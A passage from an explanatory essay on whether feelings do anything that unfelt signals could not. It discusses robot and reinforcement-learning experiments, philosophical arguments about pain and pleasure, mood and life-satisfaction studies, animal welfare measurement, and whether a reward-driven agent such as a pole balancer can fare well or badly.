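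When food and drink were plentiful, the robot survived every run. When a box blocked its view and the robot had to cross the arena between food and drink, it died in 9 of 10 runs with a low fixed α, 2 with a medium one, 4 with a high one and 5 with the hormone. So the hormone did worse than a well-chosen constant, although Lewis and Cañamero point out that they hadn't tuned the hormone.

In the last experiment, the researchers made drink scarce. In some runs, the robot got extra hormone either for eating or for drinking, no matter how little it needed the food or drink. The researchers compare this to food tasting good. The robot's discomfort is measured from 0 to 100, where 100 is death.

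| Extra "pleasure" | Deaths in 10 runs | Average discomfort |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 57.6 |
| From drink, which was scarce | 1 | 50.1 |
| From food, which was plentiful | 3 | 52.2 |

Lewis and Cañamero expected extra pleasure from the scarce drink to help, but they did not expect extra pleasure from the plentiful food to reduce discomfort too. With only ten runs per condition, the differences in deaths could easily be due to chance.

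Nothing in the design suggests that the robot enjoyed its food. The experiments therefore show that an unfelt signal can serve one function of pleasure, keeping an agent at something that is going well. They don't show that human pleasure works this way, or that feeling adds nothing in animals that have it.

### Pain as the price of acting

*Phenomenal consciousness* quotes the philosopher Jerry Fodor, who thought that, as far as anyone knows, our minds could do everything they do just as well if they weren't conscious. Kolodny and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to avoid danger. Its reward function makes it brake, and fear would seem to add nothing. Moncoucy and colleagues grant that an unconscious system could work in principle, but they think evolution would have had to take a different path to produce one.

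Kolodny and colleagues try to identify a function that pain can serve and reward can't. They borrow the idea of honest signalling from biology. Peahens can trust a peacock's tail as a sign of health because only a healthy male can bear such a burden. Begging loudly uses energy, which may likewise discourage nestlings that aren't hungry from exaggerating.

They suggest that a brain contains many competing plans, each of which "bids" for control of the body. To keep the bidding honest, the brain deducts the same amount from every plan's reserve of confidence, and pain is that deduction. A plan that has worked well in the past has a large reserve. Suppose someone picks up a very hot pot and can either drop it or carry it back to the stove. If, to invent some numbers, the deduction is 4 and the plan to carry the pot has a reserve of 10, the reserve covers the deduction and she holds on. If her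 hand blisters and the soup spills anyway, the reserve stays at 6. Another failure like this will reduce it to 2, which is too little to cover the deduction, so the next time she will drop the pot.

The proposal explains how people can push through pain for a good reason without ignoring it altogether. It also predicts that parts of the brain that represent plans keep a record of confidence separate from their record of reward. Pain should lower this confidence, and good outcomes should restore it. Kolodny and colleagues suggest looking for the confidence record in the loops that connect the cortex with the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, but they don't report having found it.

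But a computer could also do this accounting, subtracting 4 from 10, without suffering. Kolodny and colleagues reply that incurring such a loss is itself pain, appealing to a theory on which consciousness consists in certain patterns in how a system's states change. Their reply therefore depends on whether that theory is true. They also say that felt pain doesn't necessarily work better than wiring the brain to suppress bad plans directly. Evolution may have produced a system that involves pain and then been unable to replace it.

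Lacalli (2024), in *The function(s) of consciousness*, proposes instead that consciousness first evolved to let an animal's past experiences influence its motivation through memory. Dickinson and Balleine's rats, which worked for sugar-water only after tasting it while thirsty, seem to fit this idea. But simulated agents also adjust their behavior after experience, so Lacalli too must explain why the memory has to involve feeling.

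### James's argument from the match

All of this suggests that an unfelt drive could do at least some of what feelings do, but it doesn't follow that our feelings do nothing. Petrol still powers a petrol car, even though other cars run on electricity. *Towards a neuroethological approach to consciousness* distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. Conscious inessentialism is the view that most behaviour doesn't require consciousness. Epiphenomenalism is the view that consciousness is a by-product of brain activity and has no effect on anything.

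William James argued against epiphenomenalism in *The Principles of Psychology* (1890). He observed that things that are good for us are mostly pleasant and things that are bad for us are mostly painful. Burns hurt, for example, and breathing after nearly suffocating is a joy, though there are exceptions such as drunkenness. Natural selection can explain this pattern if feelings influence behaviour, because an animal that loved being burned would have stayed in the fire. But if feelings had no effect on behaviour, such an animal would have run away just as fast as the others, and selection couldn't have weeded it out. In that case, James saw no reason why burning shouldn't give "thrills of delight" and breathing cause agony.

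The argument looks very strong if each pairing is a separate accident. Suppose ten kinds of event matter to an animal, and each is equally likely to feel good or bad. The chance that all ten feelings match whether the event is good or bad for the animal is 1 in 1,024.

Epiphenomenalists reply that the pairings aren't independent. Frank Jackson pointed out in 1982 that a polar bear's coat is heavy because selection favoured warm coats, and warm coats are heavy, although the weight is no use to the bear. Similarly, selection could have favoured a brain state that makes animals avoid things, and a law of nature could make that state feel unpleasant. Burns, hunger and suffocation would then all feel bad for the same reason. Mikhalevich's by-product hypothesis could explain the match this way. In the example, one law settles all ten pairings, so the chance of a match is 1 in 2 rather than 1 in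 1,024.

This is a good reply to James's argument as he stated it, but it leaves the law unexplained. The brain state that makes animals flee could have come with delight, or with the taste of mint. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the law happened to pair it with a feeling that makes fleeing seem the natural response.

James's side has a similar problem. Suppose feelings do affect behaviour, but it is just a law of nature that pain makes animals flee. If pleasure had made them flee instead, selection would have favoured animals that felt pleasure when they were burned, and they would have survived just as well. So showing that feelings have effects isn't enough to explain why pain goes with harm, because we also have to explain why pain has the effects it does.

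### Phenomenal powers and psychophysical harmony

Hedda Hassel Mørch developed this point in 2017, arguing that James's argument succeeds only if feelings have "phenomenal powers", meaning that they produce their effects because of how they feel. On this view, pain makes people try to avoid it because it hurts, and no feeling that hurt in the same way could make people seek it, other things being equal. Selection could then explain why burns hurt without leaving it a coincidence that pain leads to avoidance.

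People seem to experience pain as *making* them want to get away, which gives the view some support. Asymbolia isn't a clear counterexample, since Mørch can say that the unpleasantness has the power, and that these patients no longer feel it. Masochists and marathon runners can have other motives that outweigh the unpleasantness. A follower of Hume would object that we never observe one thing forcing another to happen, only one thing following another, and that this is as true of pain and wanting relief as of billiard balls. Another difficulty is that nerve signals already seem to explain why the cook's arm moves. If they do, the pain can make a difference only if it is somehow part of the physical process. Mørch is sympathetic to the idea that experience is the inner nature of physical things, but this idea is at least as controversial as the claim it is meant to support.

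Brian Cutter and Dustin Crummett develop the argument into one for the existence of God. They use "psychophysical harmony" for the close fit between experiences and the physical states they accompany. Pain goes with avoidance, for example, and people who say they are in pain usually are. They argue that experiences could have been paired with brain states in vastly many ways, most of which would have lacked this fit, and that evolution can't explain the harmony because it has to work with whatever pairings there are. They conclude that the harmony is evidence for God, who would have had a reason to prefer it.

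One weakness of this argument is that nobody knows how to assign probabilities to possible laws linking brains and experiences. Another is that a good God's reasons for pairing avoidance with pain would presumably also be reasons against decades of useless back pain. Mørch's theory, if true, would explain the harmony between pain and avoidance without God. But even readers who reject the argument's conclusion may accept that this harmony needs an explanation.

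Functionalists think that pain just *is* whatever state responds to damage, commands attention, makes a person want relief and teaches her to be careful. On this view, pain couldn't have made people seek injury, any more than a brake could have been a device for speeding up. An unfelt drive that did everything pain does would also be impossible, because it would be pain and so would be felt. Lewis and Cañamero's robot isn't a counterexample, since its hormone did only a small part of what pleasure does in people. Opponents of functionalism reply that they can easily imagine a creature that acts exactly like someone in pain and feels nothing. Functionalists answer that people can also imagine water that isn't H2O, even though such water is impossible.

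## Whether an agent's situation could be judged without its feelings

Even if an agent needs its feelings to guide it, an observer might be able to judge how the agent is doing without knowing what it feels. A doctor treating the cook's burnt hand can look at the blisters, test the skin, and describe the damage better than the cook can. If the pain matters only as evidence of damage, the doctor's examination could replace it. But if the pain is itself bad for the cook, the doctor also has to find out how much her hand hurts.

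If feelings are only evidence of how someone is doing, other evidence could take their place, just as a driver with a dipstick can ignore the fuel gauge. But if feelings are part of doing well or badly, a judgment that ignores them leaves out some of what it is supposed to assess.

Feelings can be both part of an agent's welfare and signals about its situation. A man's misery at work may be bad for him and also a sign that the job doesn't suit him. If feelings are part of welfare, an observer can still judge them from outside. A vet who sees a dog limping and licking its paw doesn't share the dog's pain, but the pain is one of the things she is assessing.

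### Three theories of well-being

Value hedonists hold that only a person's feelings ultimately matter to her well-being. A perfect brain scan might replace her reports of her feelings, but it would be useful only because it showed how she felt.

On desire theories, someone's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Suppose the mother who went away for ten years chose to have her daughter thrive while she herself received false reports that the girl was miserable. The mother feels dreadful, but her desire for her daughter to thrive is satisfied. Anyone who visited the daughter would know more about this part of the mother's well-being than the mother does. Her misery also makes her life go worse, but only because she doesn't want to be miserable.

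According to objective theories, some things are good for a person whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Health, knowledge and friendship are common examples. Many philosophers who hold such a theory also include pleasure.

| Theory | Are feelings part of well-being? | Could better evidence replace them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | They are all of it | No |
| Desire theory | Yes, if the person wants to have or avoid them | Only as evidence about her other desires |
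| Objective theory that includes pleasure | They are one part | Only as evidence about the other parts |
| Objective theory that leaves pleasure out | No | Yes |

Researchers who survey well-being have to make a similar choice. Replication Index's *Subjective Indicators of Well-Being* (2025) explains that measures of positive and negative affect are rooted in hedonism, while life-satisfaction questions let people judge their lives by their own criteria. The two measures usually agree, but a composer who has spent three miserable years on a symphony might report little pleasure and still be very satisfied with her life. Averaging her two scores would hide the disagreement about which one measures her well-being.

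### Using a mood to judge a life

People's judgements of their life satisfaction may still depend on feelings, because they may consult their mood before they answer. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore thought that people often make difficult judgements by asking themselves how they feel. *Feelings-as-Information Theory* (Schwarz, 2010) says that people use feelings as they would any other information, and stop relying on them when they think the feelings come from an irrelevant source. But people notice their feelings more readily than the causes, so a man who is cheerful because the sun is out may conclude that he likes the woman he is talking to.

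In the late 1970s, the leading explanation of why sad people judged things more harshly was that sadness brought sad memories to mind. Schwarz and Clore tested this explanation in *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). They asked 61 students to describe a happy or sad event from their lives in vivid detail while sitting in an odd little room. They suggested to some students that the room might make them feel elated, and to others that it might make them feel depressed.

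Sad students who could blame the room for their sadness were as satisfied with their lives as students whose moods nobody had tried to change. Sad students who thought the room should have cheered them up were less satisfied than other sad students. All the sad students had just been thinking about something sad, so if memories were responsible for the lower satisfaction, what they were told about the room shouldn't have mattered.

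The story about the room made no difference to happy students, which the theory hadn't predicted. Schwarz and Clore first suggested that people look for explanations of bad moods because they feel mildly good most of the time. Schwarz later preferred the explanation that a bad mood signals a problem and makes people think more analytically, so they are more likely to question where the mood came from.

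In the second, much better-known experiment, a research assistant pretending to call from out of town telephoned students at the University of Illinois on sunny or rainy spring days, and 84 took part. The students reported being more satisfied with their lives on sunny days. But when the assistant began by asking about the weather, students no longer rated their lives lower on rainy days. The question seems to have reminded them that the rain might be why they felt low.

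If this is right, the students treated their moods as evidence about their lives until they found a reason to distrust that evidence. But a mood may also be more than evidence. A student who blames the rain for her gloom has no reason to think worse of her life as a whole, but she is still having a gloomy afternoon. A hedonist would say the gloom makes that afternoon worse for her, whatever caused it.

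A feeling can also be evidence for different things, depending on the question. Leonard Martin and colleagues found that good feelings can lead to negative evaluations. For example, someone who stays cheerful while reading a sad story may decide it isn't a very good sad story. An observer who knew only that the reader felt happy would probably guess that he liked the story.

### The weather in larger surveys

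The effect of the weather in 1983 was surprisingly large, at 1.7 points on a ten-point scale. Uri Simonsohn points out on the blog Data Colada that life satisfaction differs by only about 1.5 points between people who married in the past year and people who lost a husband or wife.

Larger studies have found much smaller effects. Feddersen and colleagues matched weather records to about 90,000 answers from an Australian survey. Simonsohn describes their effect as basically zero, but they thought it was real and compared it to the effect of a mild disability. Richard Lucas and Nicole Lawless studied a million Americans and found almost no effect, even on days that were unusually sunny or cloudy for the season. *The impact of daily weather conditions on life satisfaction* (Barrington-Leigh and Behzadnejad, 2017) found an effect in Canadian data, but it was small compared with the main social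 and economic influences. *Can sunshine make you happier?* (Dolan, 2025) reports a similarly slight effect in a large Chinese study.

These surveys differ from the original study in ways that could matter. The first fine day after a grey winter probably improves people's mood more than the fiftieth fine day of summer. Simonsohn replies that the difference in 1983 came from the rainy days, when students were unusually dissatisfied, and those days came well into a spell of bad weather. People who have already answered dozens of survey questions may also have attributed their mood to something else, but the Illinois students had hours to do that before the phone call too.

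Schwarz objected that his study was about how people explain their moods, not about the weather, and that the large surveys didn't measure mood. Simonsohn agrees that the surveys don't refute the theory, but they do make the weather experiment poor evidence for it, because asking about the rain can't remove an effect the rain didn't have. The room experiment doesn't have this problem, but it was small and worked only for sad students. So people probably do sometimes use their moods as evidence about their lives, but a passing mood is unlikely to change their answers as much as the 1983 study suggested.

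### What an animal feels, or what it wants

The animal welfare scientist Ian Duncan argued in the 1990s that an animal's welfare depends only on what it feels. On his view, illness and stress reduce welfare only if they make the animal feel worse, so a hen with a small tumour that she can't feel isn't badly off yet. Because hens can't tell scientists how they feel, scientists examine them and watch their behaviour to find out.

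Marian Dawkins, a biologist at Oxford, proposed a different test, based on whether an animal is healthy and has what it wants. Scientists can check both without first working out which animals are conscious. They can find out what an animal wants by offering it choices and seeing how hard it will work for each option. In the 1960s, a British government committee recommended against fine chicken wire for the floors of battery cages because it thought the wire would be uncomfortable. When researchers later let hens choose, the hens preferred the fine wire to the heavier mesh the committee had recommended.

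Dawkins argues that the case for treating animals well shouldn't have to wait for a solution to the problem of consciousness, though she doesn't deny that animals have feelings. Much of her disagreement with Duncan is therefore about evidence. They would often give a farmer the same advice, since sick and frustrated animals presumably feel bad.

Their tests give different results when an animal's health, wants and feelings don't match. The hen with the tumour is unhealthy but feels fine. The rats that kept returning to an electrified rod after brain stimulation wanted something that hurt them. In 2009, the philosopher Adam Shriver suggested that farmers could use animals genetically engineered so that pain didn't bother them. If this worked, a hen with a broken leg would still fail Dawkins's test, but on Duncan's view the farmer would have removed one of the main things wrong with her life.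 Many people would hesitate to say she was doing well. Duncan could agree with them, because a hen who can't walk also misses the pleasure of scratching about and dust-bathing.

Evidence that satisfies Dawkins may not satisfy Duncan. *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness* (Birch, Schnell and Clayton, 2020) describes an experiment in which rats had to enter a cold chamber to reach a sugary drink. They put up with lower temperatures when the drink was sweeter, and iguanas and hermit crabs have made similar trade-offs. These trade-offs show quite precisely how much a rat wants sugar, but Birch and colleagues ask whether they also show that the rat feels anything. Weighing a taste against a temperature means combining information from different senses, which researchers have often linked to consciousness, but an animal might be able to do it unconsciously.

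### How an animal treats an ambiguous sound

People who feel anxious or depressed tend to expect the worst when a situation is unclear. Animals may do the same, and *Pavlovian influences on learning differ between rats and mice* explains why this could be useful. An animal that has recently had several bad experiences is probably somewhere dangerous, so it should be more cautious when it can't tell what will happen next.

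Judgement-bias tests use this idea to look for signs of how an animal feels. *Rodent tests of depression and anxiety* describes the first such test, in which Harding and colleagues taught rats to respond differently to two tones. After one tone, pressing a lever brought a reward. After the other, pressing it caused a burst of white noise, so the rats learned not to press. The experimenters then played a tone halfway between the two. Rats living in unpredictable conditions were less likely to press the lever, as if they expected the noise.

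A later experiment shows how hard such results can be to interpret. Neville, King and colleagues (2020), in *Reward and punisher experience alter rodent decision-making in a judgement bias task*, trained rats with tones between 2 and 8 kHz. A rat that stayed where it was got a sugar pellet after a tone at one end of this range, and a puff of air, which rats dislike, after a tone at the other end. Leaving was always safe but earned nothing. When the tone was in the middle, a rat that stayed was risking the puff of air for a chance at the sugar.

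Before each session, the rats had a few or many experiences of one kind: sugar pellets, puffs of air, or recordings of the ultrasonic calls that rats make in good or bad situations. If treats put rats in a good mood, and a good mood makes them optimistic, they should have gambled more after the sugar than after the puffs of air.

The rats were most cautious after a lot of sugar and most willing to take a risk after a lot of air-puffs. The recorded calls made no difference. In a separate task, where each pellet required more lever presses than the last, the rats pressed about 174 times after many bad experiences and 159 times after many good ones.

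The problem is that a rat's choice depends on what it values as well as on what it expects. If p is the chance of sugar, R the value of the pellet and C the cost of the air-puff, a rat should stay when:

p × R > (1 − p) × C

Suppose a rat thinks that staying has a 40% chance of bringing a sugar pellet and a 60% chance of bringing an air-puff, which has a value of −1 to the rat. If a pellet is worth 3, staying makes sense, because the expected gain of 1.2 is more than the expected loss of 0.6. If the rat has just eaten a lot of sugar and another pellet is worth only 1, it should leave, because the expected gain is only 0.4. It would look more pessimistic although its expectations hadn't changed.

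Neville and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices to separate these influences. The results suggested that the rats cared more about air-puffs relative to pellets after sugar than after air-puffs, and were also more cautious in general. They didn't seem to be full, since they were just as quick to start the next trial after eating a pellet.

The sugar may have made the rats happy without the test detecting it. Or, if moods track whether things are getting better or worse, as Eldar and colleagues think, the end of the feast might have put the rats in a bad mood, which the test correctly detected. To decide, we would need another way of finding out how the rats felt. Neville and colleagues mention a meta-analysis that broadly supports judgement-bias tests, though individual results vary a good deal. In *Happy hamsters?*, for example, better housing made hamsters more optimistic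 about slightly ambiguous cues but not about truly ambiguous ones. People can at least say how they feel, but *A Review of Translational Behavioral Assays in Depression Research* notes that nobody has validated the human version of the test in patients with depression.

Other measures of animals' feelings have the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 20 tools for assessing pain in farm animals, which found weak or very weak evidence for 13 of them. Researchers have mostly checked whether observers agree, and whether animals presumed to be in pain score differently from animals presumed not to be. These checks can make a tool useful to a vet, but they don't show how much pain a given score represents.

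Dawkins thinks the difficulty of measuring feelings is a good reason to ask about health and wants instead. Duncan can reply that if what matters is hard to measure, measuring something else doesn't solve the problem.

### The same task with bigger rewards

We can read every number a simple artificial agent uses, including its reward. But we can't find out how well the agent is doing by adding up its rewards, because we can change the total as much as we like without changing anything the agent does.

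Suppose an agent's task never ends, and it discounts later rewards by a factor γ. Its value estimate for a state is the average, over whatever might happen, of:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

If we add the same number d to every reward, the value of the state goes up by:

d + γd + γ²d + … = d/(1 − γ)

With γ at 0.9 and d at 10, this is 100. The increase is the same for every state and every way of behaving, so the best way of behaving is still best by the same margin.

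The prediction error doesn't change either, once the agent's value estimates have gone up by the right amount:

new δ = (r + d) + γ[V(next) + d/(1 − γ)] − [V(present) + d/(1 − γ)]

The two terms containing d/(1 − γ) add up to −d, which cancels the extra d in the reward and leaves the original δ.

The rat in the maze, for example, had an error of 2.4 when it found the crumb. If every reward is 10 higher, the crumb is worth 12 instead of 2, and the value estimates for the junction and the next spot rise from 5 and 6 to 105 and 106. The error is 12 + 0.9 × 106 − 105, which is 2.4 again.

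The agent does notice the change at first because, as Daswani and Leike point out, its estimates need time to adapt. If the rat still had its old estimates when the rewards went up, its error would be 12.4, and it would keep getting pleasant surprises until its estimates adjusted. After that, neither its behaviour nor its errors would show that the rewards had ever been lower.

### Is the pole balancer suffering?

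Tomasik (2014), in *Do Artificial Reinforcement-Learning Agents Matter Morally?*, applies this to an agent that pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on it. The agent's reward is 0 as long as the pole stays up and −1 when it falls. Suppose someone stands the pole up again after every fall, so that the task never ends.

This agent gets 0 at every step while the pole is up and −1 when it falls, which sounds like a grim existence. If we add 1 to every reward, it gets 1 at every step while the pole is up and 0 when it falls, which sounds like a mostly pleasant one. But once the agent has learned the task, it will push the cart in exactly the same way in both versions.

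Tomasik thinks it would be absurd if the difference between happiness and suffering depended on a minus sign, since a computer stores both positive and negative numbers as strings of 0s and 1s. He quotes Len Schubert's observation that if someone shifted a robot's rewards to make them all positive, the robot would still yell for help when injured, so it is hard to believe that the shift would get rid of its pain.

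We can tell from the rewards that the agent does better when the pole is up than when it is down, but not whether either state is good or bad for it. Similarly, someone might know that one flat is five degrees warmer than another without knowing whether either is warm enough to live in. The prediction error doesn't help, because it is the same in both versions.

Most people would say that the pole balancer has no feelings and isn't faring well or badly. Tomasik disagrees because he thinks sentience comes in degrees and even simple learning agents deserve a very small amount of moral concern. But even if we were sure the agent had feelings, we still couldn't tell from the reward whether they were pleasant.

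### Finding the zero point

To break the tie, we need something that marks the line between good and bad for the agent. One idea is to let it switch itself off and receive a reward of 0 from then on. If it gets −1 at every step while running, it will switch itself off, but if we add 2 to each of those rewards, it will keep running.

Tomasik points out that whether an agent would choose to switch off depends on the value it gives to being off. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of −1 at every step is worth −10 in total. If the designer had set the value of being off at −20, the agent would stay on, however bad those rewards seemed. Evolution may have done something similar to animals, which might cling to life even when it is miserable. Tomasik also observes that he could still tell pleasure from pain if he knew exactly when he would die and could do nothing about it.

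For people, a better version of this test compares an experience with being unconscious. A patient may want a general anaesthetic for an operation, but few people would want one for a concert they were enjoying. Unconsciousness is a natural zero point for feelings because an unconscious person feels nothing. The test works because being awake feels like something to the patient. We can't assume that being on feels like anything to the pole balancer, and we would be making up any value we gave to its being off.

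Tomasik finds it more plausible that bad states are those an agent tries to escape and to avoid in future. Vomiting may be the best response to food poisoning, for example, but it should still feel bad, or people would go on eating spoiled food. This criterion suits injuries and poisons, but we could equally well describe the pole balancer as seeking an upright pole or as avoiding a fallen one.

An agent's internal workings might settle the matter. The pole balancer uses a single number that can be positive or negative. Brain cells can't fire at a negative rate, so brains may need separate signals for good news and bad news. In 2002, Nathaniel Daw and colleagues proposed a model in which dopamine signals good news, serotonin signals bad news, and the total prediction error is the difference between them. In such a brain, reward and punishment would differ by more than their sign. Researchers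 would still have to learn which signal goes with feeling bad, but they could ask people how they feel as the signals change, then look for the same signals in other mammals. This method wouldn't help much with the pole balancer, which has no such signals and can't say how it feels.

A desire theorist might think we don't need a zero point. The agent's goal is to keep the pole up, so it is doing well when the pole is up, whatever numbers the designer used. It would seem to pass the second part of Dawkins's test, since it has what it "wants". But hardly anyone thinks things are going well for a thermostat in a warm room, though it also has what it "wants".

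The desire theorist can reply that a thermostat doesn't really want anything, because it can't learn or predict. The pole balancer can do both. If she still denies that it is doing well, she may be assuming that getting what one wants is good only for agents that can feel. She would then need to know whether an agent had feelings to judge its situation, even if she didn't need to know what those feelings were.
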